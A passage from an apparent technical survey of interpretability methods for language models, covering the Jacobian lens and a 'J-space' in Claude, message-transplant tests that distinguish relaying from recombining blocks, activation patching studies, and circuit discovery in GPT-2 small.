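1. Run the model on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens and store the stream vector *h*<sub>ℓ,*t*</sub> at every layer ℓ and position *t*.
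2. Calculate how a small change to that vector would change the final stream vector at position *t* and at each later position *t*′. These derivatives form a Jacobian matrix.
3. Average the matrices over all pairs of positions and all passages, which leaves one *d* × *d* matrix per layer.
4. Combine this matrix with the unembedding, which gives one vector per layer for each token in the vocabulary.

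In symbols, if *u<sub>y</sub>* is the unembedding vector of token *y*, then

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{passage}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad v_y = J_\ell^\top u_y$$

The dot product of the J-lens vector *v<sub>y</sub>* with a stream vector estimates how strongly that stream vector promotes *y* in an average context. Ranking all tokens by this score gives a readout of words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

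An older method, the logit lens, uses the identity matrix in place of *J*<sub>ℓ</sub>, which assumes that a direction has the same meaning in every layer. Gurnee and colleagues compared the methods on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The Jacobian lens recovered the concepts more reliably on all six, though the improvement was small on questions like the one about the spider.

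Averaging over contexts separates a signal's general tendency from how the model uses it in one passage, but it can miss a signal whose effects cancel out. Suppose a step along direction *a* raises the logit of "Paris" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, while a step along *b* always raises it by 0.5. The average effects are 0 and 0.5, so the lens finds *b* and misses *a*, even though *a* has the larger effect in every context. Some real channels probably resemble *a*. The inhibition signal in GPT-2 small represents the order of two names, so the same value favours "Mary" in one prompt and "John" in another. Its average effect on either name should therefore be near zero.

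### A space that is not a subspace

The vocabulary contains more tokens than the stream has dimensions, and the J-lens vectors together span the stream. Any stream vector is therefore a sum of J-lens vectors, provided that the sum can have enough terms. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space by allowing only short sums with no negative coefficients:

$$\mathcal{J}_\ell = \Big\{ \sum_{y \in S} a_y v_y \;:\; a_y \ge 0,\; |S| \le k \Big\}$$

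Gurnee and colleagues usually set *k* to 25 or less. For example, with *k* = 1 and three J-lens vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. The rays span the plane, but almost no point in the plane is on them. To split an actual stream vector into a J-space component and a remainder, they use an algorithm that picks J-lens vectors one at a time to improve the fit. The split is approximate, because the vectors overlap and different selections can fit almost equally well.

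Measured by the number of directions it can use, the J-space is therefore about as wide as the stream, but it uses only a small number of vectors at any moment. To cut this channel, an analyst has to identify the active vectors again at every position and layer, rather than delete a fixed subspace as Wang did with two directions in GPT-2.

### Where it operates and how much it holds

Gurnee and colleagues number layers by depth, from 0 to 100. In roughly the first third of the model, the readouts look random. From about layer 38, they concentrate on a few words, and the same word tends to stay at the top across neighbouring positions. After about layer 92, they mostly give the next token. So only the layers between about 38 and 92 have J-space content that persists across neighbouring positions and differs from the output.

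These measurements all depend on the lens, which might simply fail in early layers. One experiment checks the lower boundary without it. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the embedding of a country name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, (1 − α)*e<sub>B</sub>* + α*e<sub>A</sub>*, and measured how far the stream vector *h*(α) had moved from one pure case to the other:

$$s(\alpha) = \frac{\big(h(\alpha) - h(0)\big)^\top \big(h(1) - h(0)\big)}{\lVert h(1) - h(0) \rVert^2}$$

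In early layers, *s* rose roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them. This is good evidence that processing changes at that depth, but weaker evidence that the J-space has a special role, because the rest of the stream vector also switched, though somewhat less sharply and a little later.

To measure capacity, they added J-lens vectors to the sum until the next one improved the fit no more than a random vector would. The median number of vectors added was about 25 in the band and close to zero before it. The selected vectors explained at most 10 per cent of the variance in the stream beyond what random vectors explained.

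The J-space seems to hold a few topics at a time, each spread over many related word vectors, so 25 vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were among the top 25 readouts anywhere in the band, and only one or two in a single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list appeared in these readouts after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. When the list switched to a new category, the old words disappeared within a few tokens.

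### How widely the vectors connect

Many components should read from a global channel and many should write to it. To test the reading side, Gurnee and colleagues fed a unit vector *v* from one layer into the MLP of the next and compared the size of the output with the median for random unit vectors *r*:

$$\text{gain}(v) = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(v) \rVert}{\operatorname{median}_r \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(r) \rVert}$$

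They call this an approximation because an MLP may respond differently to *v* when the stream contains other signals. They also looked for the direction that best matches each neuron's weights. One set of candidates came from a sparse autoencoder, a dictionary method that expresses each stream vector as a sum of a few learned features. They sorted these features into six groups by how strongly each one concentrates on a few J-lens vectors, and sampled the same number from each group.

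| Measure | J-space directions | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of the next MLP | up to about 10 | about 1 for directions that single neurons write |
| Neurons that match a J-lens vector better than any direction from neurons in adjacent layers | 60–65% in the band | about 15% before the band; 50% by chance |
| Neurons whose read vector best matches a feature in the most concentrated group | up to 42% | 6% for the least concentrated group; 17% by chance |

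Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports an advantage of about a hundredfold in some parts of the network. It does not tie that number to a particular experiment, so the tenfold gain is the safer figure.

Part of the advantage on the reading side follows from how the vectors are made. Consider the last MLP before the end of the model, with normalisation left out. If neuron *m* has read vector *r<sub>m</sub>*, write vector *w<sub>m</sub>* and average slope *ḡ*′<sub>*m*</sub>, the chain rule gives

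$$v_y = u_y + \sum_m \bar g'_m \,(w_m^\top u_y)\, r_m$$

The second term is a weighted sum of the read vectors of neurons that promote or suppress *y*. J-lens vectors therefore contain the read vectors of later neurons, so they would match those neurons to some degree in any network. A fairer control would map random final-layer directions back through the same *J*<sub>ℓ</sub><sup>⊤</sup> and measure their gain.

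This problem does not affect the evidence about writing, because *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> contains no weights from earlier layers. Neurons in the preceding layer still write more strongly along J-lens vectors than along random directions. The objection also applies less to the sparse autoencoder's features, because they come from activations rather than derivatives, although Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to sort them. Reading connections are strongest early in the band, and writing connections are strongest late in it.

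A global channel must also carry signals between token positions. Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads whose OV matrices strongly amplify J-lens vectors and preserve their identity, so that the output for "France" resembles the vector for "France" more than the vector for any other word. They selected the top 1 per cent of heads in the band by these two criteria. They found no comparably distinct group of heads for other sets of directions, including randomly rotated J-lens vectors.

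When they set the outputs of the selected heads to zero, 67 per cent of the top 25 readouts remained at the most affected layers, compared with 86 per cent when they ablated random heads from the same layers. The predicted next token changed at 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for the random heads. In another test, the researchers added a J-lens vector to the stream while the model read the user's message, then asked the model to name the thought it detected. Ablating the selected heads cut correct reports from 54 to 9 per cent, while ablating random heads did not reduce them. This is the strongest structural evidence, because the researchers identified components that move the content and confirmed their role by intervention.

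Attention reads J-space directions mainly through its value weights, and less through its query and key weights. Signals that affect where attention heads attend, like the inhibition signal, may therefore travel largely outside the J-space.

### Swapping one country for another

If several readers use one shared signal, a single change to that signal should affect all of them in the right way. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with prompts about the capital, language and continent of France. They took the J-lens vectors for "France" and "China" as the two columns of a matrix *V* and exchanged their coordinates in the stream:

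$$c = V^{+} h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Multiplying *h* by the pseudoinverse *V*<sup>+</sup> gives the amount of each vector in *h*, and σ swaps the two amounts. If *h* contains 3 units of "France" and 0.5 of "China", *h*′ contains 0.5 and 3. The part of *h* at right angles to both vectors stays the same. After this swap at every position across a band of middle layers, the model answered "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia".

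The full experiment had 192 trials, covering countries, months, animals and numbers, with four questions for each category. The model gave the answer for the new concept in 76 trials (40 per cent), and in 101 when the swap was doubled in strength. The swap succeeded most often when the stream had originally contained a large amount of the old concept's J-lens vector. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with numbers. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that the vectors for number words miss. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

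The vector for "China" might also contain a little of "Beijing", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on questions with one unspoken intermediate step. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that later layers still had to work out the answer.

They also estimated how much information bypasses the J-space. For 90 such questions, they derived a direction for the intermediate concept from average activations, without using the lens, and split it into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61 per cent of questions. Swapping the remainder did so on 28 per cent. This fell to 6 per cent when they held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original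 values, so the J-space is close to being the only route for this information in these questions.

### Suppressing the J-space

A swap tests one concept at a time, so to test the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the stream's component along the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, in either a narrower or a wider band of layers. They spared the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens so that the ablation would not simply prevent the model from producing its answer.

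On ordinary text, most predictions changed much less than on multi-step questions. The effects on a set of fourteen tasks were uneven:

| Little or no loss, even with the widest band | Fell well below the intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Questions with an unspoken intermediate step |
| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Extracting an answer from a passage | Trivia questions |
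| Judging sentiment | Translation and summarisation |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets |

Accuracy on the multi-step questions fell almost to zero with the widest band. On school mathematics problems, accuracy fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps took the place of intermediate results otherwise held in the J-space.

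Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model needs the J-space for flexible reasoning but not for routine processing. The table also fits a simpler description. In the left column, the model chooses a label, option or passage it has been given, while in the right column it mostly has to supply its own words. Deleting directions that promote words might make the tasks in the right column harder even if they involved no reasoning. Trivia questions support this reading, since many need only one remembered fact.

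Other results count against this account. The model still predicted ordinary text well, which also requires it to supply words. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space as the model processed a Spanish passage, the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. So some generation bypasses the J-space. Multi-step questions with a list of possible answers would help distinguish the two accounts.

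### Limits and an outside assessment

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark and see close parallels with the brain in the J-space's limited capacity, wide connections and use of one representation for many tasks. They wrote their commentary during an exchange with Jack Lindsey, who supervised the research, and some of the experiments were responses to their questions, so the commentary is an informed review rather than an independent replication. Other groups can repeat the measurements because Gurnee and colleagues have released their code and the lens works on models with public weights.

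Dehaene and Naccache's main reservation was about sudden, competitive entry into the workspace. The experiment with mixed country names partly addresses it. In a more direct test of competition, the model copied a sentence while keeping a concept in mind and working out 3² − 2. The computed answer reached the top five readouts in 72 per cent of trials, compared with 95 per cent when the calculation was the only extra task. When the model kept two concepts in mind without doing a calculation, they hardly interfered with each other. Capacity is therefore limited, but Dehaene and Naccache think it is unclear whether the limits resemble those of people.

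They also point out that the J-space has no neurons of its own and uses the same units that carry everything else, whereas the theory predicts a dedicated population of cells with long connections. The J-space therefore cannot be one of the blocks in a partition if the blocks are sets of whole components.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge a more basic difference from the theory. They find no clearly separable input processors and no evidence that the computation outside the J-space consists of self-contained modules with specific functions. Broadcast also happens within a single forward pass, without the brain's feedback loops, so a "global" channel in a transformer reaches only later layers. Earlier layers can receive a result from later ones only after the model has produced a token and taken it as input.

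The role of a J-space signal can also depend on depth. In an experiment based on a test that Dehaene and Naccache suggested, the model read a sentence that implied a country, then had to name either that country or a different one. Ablating the implied country's J-lens vector in layers 38 to 54 hardly affected the model's ability to name that country when asked to, but made the model about five times as likely to name it when asked for a different one. In layers 75 to 92, the same ablation made the model less likely to name the implied country under both instructions. An analyst who treated the J-space as one uniform channel would miss this difference.

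The lens also has no vector for a concept that takes several tokens to write, so "blackmail" appears only as "black". Gurnee and colleagues built an extension from the model's average activations just before a given word. They used it to swap "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven", which changed the composer's nationality in the model's answer from Russian to German. But the extension needs a list of words in advance, and it sometimes shows the final answer too early, in place of the intermediate concept. The researchers also don't know what causes a signal to enter the J-space.

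### A channel without blocks

Sonnet 4.5 seems to use the J-space for only part of an arithmetic calculation. For the prompt "(4+17)\*2+7=", the J-lens readouts contain 21, then 42, then 49. Replacing 21 with 63 changes the answer to 133, while replacing 42 with 63 changes it to 70. The effect of 63 depends on the step at which it enters, as expected if later components operate on the values they read. But swapping out the J-lens vectors for 4 or 17 has almost no effect, so the first addition seems to take place outside the J-space. The lens shows when the sum becomes available but not which components added the numbers. When Gurnee and colleagues traced the whole calculation as a graph, most of the influence on the output passed through the part of the stream outside the J-space.

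Two different models could produce most of the evidence for a global channel. In one, a group of components does arithmetic, another recalls facts about countries, and they exchange results through the J-space. In the other, every component contributes to many tasks, and all of them read and write the same word vectors. Both models could show high gains, successful swaps and selective damage after suppression, but only the first has local blocks. The connection measurements cannot distinguish the two models, because they measure how many neurons match J-lens vectors, not whether the neurons that process countries communicate mainly with one another.

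A shared format can hide real blocks, because if every writer matches every reader along the same directions, the average coupling between blocks rises towards the average within them. To avoid this, an analyst could remove the J-space component from each writer's output before building the graph, then find and test communities in the usual way. Wang found communities in GPT-2 and other small or older models. Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude and do not know whether small models have a comparable J-space, so the two results cannot simply be combined.

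## Testing whether a receiving block computes or only relays

After finding a channel between two blocks, an analyst still has to work out how the blocks divide the task. Suppose one block represents who holds each object and another represents where each person is. When the model is asked "Where is the football?", the second block outputs the correct location, but it fails if the analyst cuts the channel. Two computations could explain this. In recombination, the first block sends the name of the person holding the football, and the second looks up that person's location. In relay, the first block has already computed the football's location, and the second only passes it on.

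Ablation cannot distinguish relay from recombination, because both need the message. It shows that information passes through the channel, but not which block did the computation. An analyst who describes the second block as the one that looks up locations would be correct only if that block recombines information rather than relaying it.

### One transplanted message, three possible answers

He and Wu, whose tests come from research on global workspace theory, separate the two computations by transplanting a message. They run the model on one input, the recipient, and replace the sender's message with the message it produced on another input, the donor.

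| Input | Who holds the football | Where Jeff is | Where Bill is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Jeff | room | hospital |
| Donor | Bill | does not matter | kitchen |

If the receiver ignores the transplanted message, the model still answers "room". If the receiver relays the sender's answer, the model answers "kitchen", which was correct for the donor. If the receiver combines the message with its own memory, it looks up the transplanted name, Bill, in the recipient's records, and the model answers "hospital", which is correct for neither input.

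Let *H*(*o*) be the person who holds object *o* and *L*(*p*) the place where person *p* is, with subscripts for recipient and donor. The three predictions are

$$X = L_r(H_r(o)), \qquad Y = L_d(H_d(o)), \qquad Z = L_r(H_d(o))$$

An ordinary patch uses a donor that differs from the recipient only in the sender's facts. The locations are then the same, *L<sub>d</sub>* = *L<sub>r</sub>*, so *Y* and *Z* are the same word. If Bill were in the hospital in both inputs, relay and recombination would both predict "hospital". He and Wu therefore use only input pairs whose three answers all differ, and they choose the pairs from the facts alone, before seeing any output.

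### A model with known blocks

He and Wu's 6.9-million-weight model has four blocks: the two record readers of the football example and two blocks with no records. The model computes each token of its answer in four rounds. In every round each block writes a packet of 640 numbers, and the model mixes the packets into one message for all the blocks:

$$b^{r+1} = \sum_e \pi^r_e\, p^r_e$$

Here *p<sub>e</sub><sup>r</sup>* is the packet from block *e* in round *r*, and the learned weights π determine how much of each packet enters the message. In the next round, each reading block forms a query partly from the message and uses it to search its own records. The output depends on the receiver's state and what it retrieved, but not directly on the message. Training rewarded only correct final answers and did not specify what the blocks should send.

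He and Wu apply four tests in order, each aimed at an explanation that the previous one leaves open.

| Test | What the analyst changes | What a positive result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Sets the message to zero for every block | The receiver ignores the channel |
| Content use | Replaces the sender's packet with its packet from the donor | The receiver only relays the sender's answer |
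| Mechanism | Restores or installs the receiver's queries | The message changes the answer without changing what the receiver looks up |
| Breadth | Sends one packet to three receivers with different records | Only one receiver can use the message |

Four trained copies of the model correctly answered 98 per cent of the questions that need both kinds of record. Setting the message to zero lowered accuracy on these questions by 69 to 78 percentage points, to between 21 and 27 per cent, but lowered accuracy on questions that need only one kind by at most 2.3 points. The best possible use of the receiver's own records would have given 46 to 53 per cent on the questions that need both kinds, so the models relied on the message more than their design required.

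**Content use.** After the transplant, the models gave the combined answer in 97.2 per cent of 2,048 cases, the donor's answer in 1.0 per cent and the original answer in 0.7 per cent. Without intervention, they gave the combined answer in 0.4 per cent. As a control, He and Wu transplanted the packet from the last round, which no block reads, and no output changed.

The message can reach the output either by changing what the receiver retrieves or by changing its internal state directly. To separate these two routes, He and Wu paired each of the two messages with each of the two sets of queries. The table gives the share of combined answers.

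| | Receiver's original queries | Queries caused by the transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 0.4% | 97.2% |
| Transplanted message | 0.4% | 97.2% |

The answer depends on the queries. Restoring the original queries while leaving the new message in place brought back the original output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. Installing the new queries without the new message reproduced the transplant's output in 2,047. Both tests are needed because, if the change in the answer required the new message and the new queries together, restoring the original queries would still undo it, but installing the new ones alone would not reproduce it. Random changes to the queries of the same size as the restoration left 93 to 97 per cent of the effect in place. The queries are also specific to a particular person. With a second donor in which someone called Cara received the ball, installing only the queries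 caused by that donor's packet produced Cara's location in 572 of 586 cases, compared with 2 before.

In another version of the model, one sender stores who holds what, and three receivers store people's locations, colours and access rights. After a single packet was transplanted, all three receivers gave answers that combined it with their own information in 84 per cent of cases, up from 3 per cent. All three copied the donor's answers in none of the cases.

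### Models that relay

A test that always reported recombination would give the same results on these models, so He and Wu also ran it on networks whose computation they knew. In two small networks, the output could depend only on the sender's packet, so the receiver could only relay. In two others, the receiver had to look up the answer in its own records. All four networks answered every question correctly but failed on most when the channel was cut. The transplant produced the donor's answer in all 1,024 cases for each relaying network and the combined answer in all 1,024 for each recombining network.

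A more realistic comparison uses two models with the same architecture and starting weights. In both, the sender can read both kinds of record, so it could work out the answer alone. While training one of them, He and Wu scrambled the receiver's records on every question that needed both kinds, which made those records useless. They scrambled nothing during testing.

| Result on 512 questions | Receiver's records scrambled in training | Records left intact |
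|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 511 | 512 |
| Correct with the message set to zero | 45 | 121 |
| Ordinary patch gives the donor's answer | 512 | 512 |
| Three-answer transplant gives the donor's answer | 511 | 0 |
| Three-answer transplant gives the combined answer | 0 | 512 |

One model relays and the other recombines, although accuracy, ablation and the ordinary patch suggest that they work in the same way. He and Wu confirmed the difference by altering the records at test time. The relaying model's answers followed the sender's copy of the records in 1,168 of 1,171 cases, and the recombining model's answers followed the receiver's copy in all 1,171.

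When He and Wu scrambled the receiver's records on only a quarter of the two-record questions, all four models relayed, each giving the donor's answer in at least 428 of 512 cases. But when they scrambled nothing, models recombined even though their sender could read everything. An analyst therefore cannot infer which block computes the answer from how the blocks are connected or what information each can reach.

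In the remaining outcome, the message has no effect. This happened in two models where a single block could read all the records and computed the answers by itself. The channel was built into the design and the models answered everything correctly, but replacing the message to all the blocks with one from a donor run changed none of 2,048 outputs.

### A channel that seems unnecessary

In all these models, the message is the only route between the blocks. He and Wu also trained two models with a second learned connection between the two reading blocks. They set the message to zero on half of the training examples so that either route could support the task. The figures below are answer counts out of 512.

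| Intervention | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers lost when the message is zero | 22 | 6 |
| Correct answers lost when the message comes from an unrelated input | 96 | 84 |
| New combined answers after the transplant | 76 | 134 |
| New combined answers after random noise of the same size | 3 | 2 |

The channel seems hardly to matter when the message is set to zero, but the transplant shows that the receiving block uses what the channel carries. The two tests disagree partly because these models were trained with zeroed messages but not with misleading ones. Substituting a message from an unrelated input would have warned the analyst that the zeroing result was unreliable, though it would not have shown whether the sending or receiving block did the computing.

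The number of new combined answers probably understates how much the receiver uses the message, because the second route was still delivering the original name. The test of mechanism shows where the receiver uses the information but not how it arrived, because restoring the receiver's queries also undid nearly all the changes that He and Wu made through the second route. To measure each route's share of the effect, they had to transplant along each route separately. The message accounted for 48% of the effect in one model and 64% in the other, and the second route accounted for the rest.

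### The test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct

He and Wu also tried the tests of content and mechanism on an ordinary pretrained transformer, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model first answers a question about who owns something by giving a name. The user then shows it a table of names and locker codes and asks for the code of the person it named. He and Wu replaced the layer 4 residual stream vector at the name with the vector from a donor conversation.

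Combined answers, in which the model gives the recipient's code for the donor's person, rose from 12 to 71 out of 128. To study the mechanism, He and Wu restored or installed attention weights instead of queries, at the position where the model answers and in layers 20 to 27. Both interventions worked in 70 of the 72 cases where the transplant had changed the output. Random weights that differed by the same amount worked in 2 of the 72. The same intervention in layers 5 to 12 never worked.

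This is good evidence that Qwen uses the name to decide where in the table to look, but it provides little evidence about relay. The table appears after the name, and a transformer's attention cannot read later tokens, so the vector at the name could not have contained the donor's code. Recombination was therefore the only way to use the message. The layer 4 vector also probably represents little more than the name, in which case the transplant amounts to changing one word in the conversation.

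Information could also reach the output by other routes. The transplant left 56 of the 128 outputs unchanged, 12 of which were already combined answers. Removing the information that later positions read from the name reduced the number of correct answers only from 100 to 69, so the model can often find the owner elsewhere in the text. The sender and receiver were two token positions that He and Wu knew from the design of the task, not groups of components from a partition.

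### When the blocks are not given in advance

In a pretrained model, whether the receiving block computes or only relays depends on where the analyst draws its boundary. *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) patched the residual stream at the last token from a donor prompt into a recipient prompt, in 18 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In one example, the donor prompt asks for the city in a story, and the recipient prompt asks a different question about another story, set in Paris. In Pythia-2.8B, a patch before layer 13 changed nothing. A patch at layer 15 or 16 made the model answer the donor's question about the recipient's story ("Paris"), and a patch after layer 27 made it give the donor's own answer. A receiver that starts just after layer 16 therefore computes the answer, while one that starts after layer 27 only relays it.

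In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) found the same sequence in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using stories about who put which drink in which container. Patches between layers 34 and 52 produced an answer that was correct for neither story, and patches after layer 56 produced the donor's answer. The model therefore seems to look up the drink between layers 52 and 56. Moving the boundary can show which layers perform a computation even when the blocks are unknown.

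If the answer does not change, the patch may have been applied at too late a layer. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports that inserting the representation of an intermediate fact, such as a person's country, helps Qwen models answer a question that builds on it, but only when the insertion is made in early to middle layers. A model can also contain information that it does not use. *Slot Machines* (2026) describes prompts in which the tokens for one character also contain information about the previous character. Patching that extra information did not affect answers about the previous character, but patching the previous character's own tokens did.

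A donor's answer is also weaker evidence of relay than it looks, because the message might be a pointer to a word in the recipient's text. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (*Mixing Mechanisms*, 2025) chose donors for which different kinds of message would lead to different answers. In their recipient, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, in that order, and the question is about Tim. In the donor, Ann is second in the list and loves pie, and the question is about Ann.

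| What the transplanted vector contains | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The position of the right clause (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the word "pie" in the text | pie |
| The finished answer | pie |

To separate the last two rows, they changed the donor's answer to "cod", a word that does not appear in the recipient. Patching just before the layer where gemma-2-2b-it retrieves its answer no longer produced the donor's answer, but patching one layer later did. The earlier vector was therefore a pointer, although the original test's result would have fitted relay equally well. In He and Wu's fully relaying model, restoring the receiver's queries undid none of the changed answers, which is evidence against a pointer there.

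All nine models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied used a mix of position, name and pointer, and position dominated only near the ends of a long list. An analyst who expected the message to be a name could easily misread these results, so the donors must be chosen to cover every plausible kind of message.

These experiments use whole runs of layers as the receiving block, so they can't reveal whether different components within those layers produce the answer for different prompts. In Pythia-2.8B, Variengien and Winsor found that head L22H9 contributes directly to the answer when the city is Cusco but not for other cities. A receiving block made of individual heads could therefore pass the test on one set of prompts and fail it on another.

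The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small would suit a test of blocks made of components, because earlier work has identified both a sender (the inhibition heads) and a receiver (the mover heads). The right answer to "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the first name. The right answer to a donor prompt, "When Paul and Anna went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", is "Anna", the second name. The analyst would transplant the inhibition signal from the donor prompt into only the mover heads' queries in the first prompt. The model should then answer "Mary" if the signal has no effect, "Anna" if the mover heads relay an answer contained in the signal, and "John" if the signal only makes them avoid the first name. Merullo and colleagues found that the signal represents the order of the names, which favours "John".

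If a clustering algorithm found the two blocks, the analyst would have to guess what each contributes before they could choose a donor for which the answers differ. The same requirement applies to the J-space, which He and Wu suggest testing this way once researchers have identified the components that read it.

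## Comparison with circuit analysis

Unlike a partition, circuit analysis starts from one behaviour and looks only for the parts responsible for it. Circuit analysis also identified the connections that served as test cases for channels, such as the one from the inhibition heads to the mover heads in GPT-2 small.

### How an analyst finds a circuit

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, write prompts that elicit it, and pick a number that measures it, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one.
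2. Write a second version of each prompt that lacks the information the behaviour depends on.
3. Patch values from the second version into runs on the first, working backwards from the output. This identifies the components that affect the score directly, then the components that affect those.
4. Ablate everything else and check whether the remainder still produces the behaviour.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) followed this procedure for the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one on 99.3 per cent of 100,000 prompts, with an average difference of 3.56. The second version of each prompt contained three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and none was the right answer.

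Their method, path patching, changes only the signal between a head and a chosen receiver. The analyst inserts the head's output from the second prompt only along paths to the receiver that pass through no other attention head, then recomputes everything after the receiver. They took the logits as the first receiver, then the heads that affect the logits, and so on, and found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

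| Heads | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Mover heads | 3 | Attend to the name that occurs once and raise its logit |
| Suppressing heads | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Inhibition heads | 4 | Change the mover heads' queries so that they avoid the repeated name |
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads | 9 | Detect the repetition and pass on where the name first occurred |
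| Backup heads | 8 | Copy the name when the mover heads are missing |

The circuit contains no MLPs because Wang and colleagues left them intact. When they did remove all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could not do the task, so the circuit relies on components it does not include.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let *M* be the whole model, *C* a circuit and *F*(*C*) the average score when every component outside *C* has its average output. Wang and colleagues judge a circuit by three criteria:

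- **Faithfulness.** The circuit performs about as well as the model, so |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small.
- **Completeness.** The circuit and the model still perform alike after the same damage, so |*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)| is small for every set *K* of components in the circuit.
- **Minimality.** Every component *v* in the circuit matters in some situation. For each *v* there is a set *K* of other circuit components such that, once *K* is gone, removing *v* as well changes the score a lot.

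Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism, A and B, and scores 1 if at least one of them works. The circuit A is faithful because it also scores 1. It is incomplete because removing A from both the circuit and the model leaves an empty circuit, which scores 0, and a model that still scores 1. The circuit that contains both copies is complete. It is also minimal, because removing one component of A lowers the score from 1 to 0 once B is gone, even though it has no effect while B is present.

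The 26-head circuit reached 87 per cent of the model's score, falling short by 0.46 logits. Every head passed the minimality test, some by only about 1 per cent of the model's score. The circuit also looked complete when *K* was a random set or a whole class of heads. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst *K*, they found gaps of up to 3.09 logits. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers did not work out what the sets had in common.

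Ranking circuits by faithfulness alone would have favoured a worse one. A simpler version without the backup and suppressing heads came within 0.1 logits of the model, closer than the full circuit did, but random removals quickly showed that it was incomplete.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict errors on new prompts. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, it should make mistakes when both names occur twice. They tested this by adding a sentence that mentioned the correct name again before the other person gave something away. The model then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the added sentence repeated the giver's name instead. They concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit, but the result is still good evidence that the model uses the mechanism they describe.

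A faithfulness score such as 87 per cent also depends on the ablation method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that a circuit's score changes when the analyst removes edges instead of whole components. The score was also lower when the analyst replaced outputs with those from other prompts instead of with averages, and it rose with the number of prompts in the average.

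These criteria also apply to blocks. For example, ablating the other components in a proposed block's layers tests the block's faithfulness.

### Automated edge pruning

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automates the search with an algorithm called ACDC. The algorithm starts from the full graph, visits the components one at a time, and patches each incoming edge with its value from the second prompt. If the output changes by less than a threshold τ, ACDC deletes the edge. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit whose output differs more from the full model's.

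ACDC needs at least one run of the model per edge. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of all edges at once from two forward passes and one backward pass:

$$\text{effect of } (u,v) \;\approx\; (\Delta'_u - \Delta_u)^\top\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_v}$$

Here Δ<sub>*u*</sub> and Δ′<sub>*u*</sub> are the writer's outputs on the two prompts and *x<sub>v</sub>* is the reader's input. The estimate assumes that the score changes in proportion to the input, and it can be very inaccurate. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits of equal size in models with more than 160 million weights. ACDC's circuits kept 79 to 99 per cent of the model's accuracy, while those from an improved version of attribution patching kept 2 to 15 per cent.

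*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) instead trains a mask for every edge by gradient descent. The method exactly recovered the circuits of two models that researchers had compiled from known programs, and it ran on CodeLlama-13B, which is about a hundred times larger than the models usually studied. In *LM Transparency Tool*, Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) describe a tool that traces each prediction backwards without patching, using how much every component contributed to the stream. They report that this is about a hundred times faster than patching. Because a component's contribution does not establish its causal effect, the result still needs to be tested by intervention.

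### From components to learned features

Heads and neurons often have several unrelated functions, so some researchers build circuits from the features that sparse dictionary methods learn. The features of a sparse autoencoder describe what a vector contains but not how the model computed it. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so its features can replace the MLP's neurons in a circuit.

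Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a report from Anthropic, use cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones:

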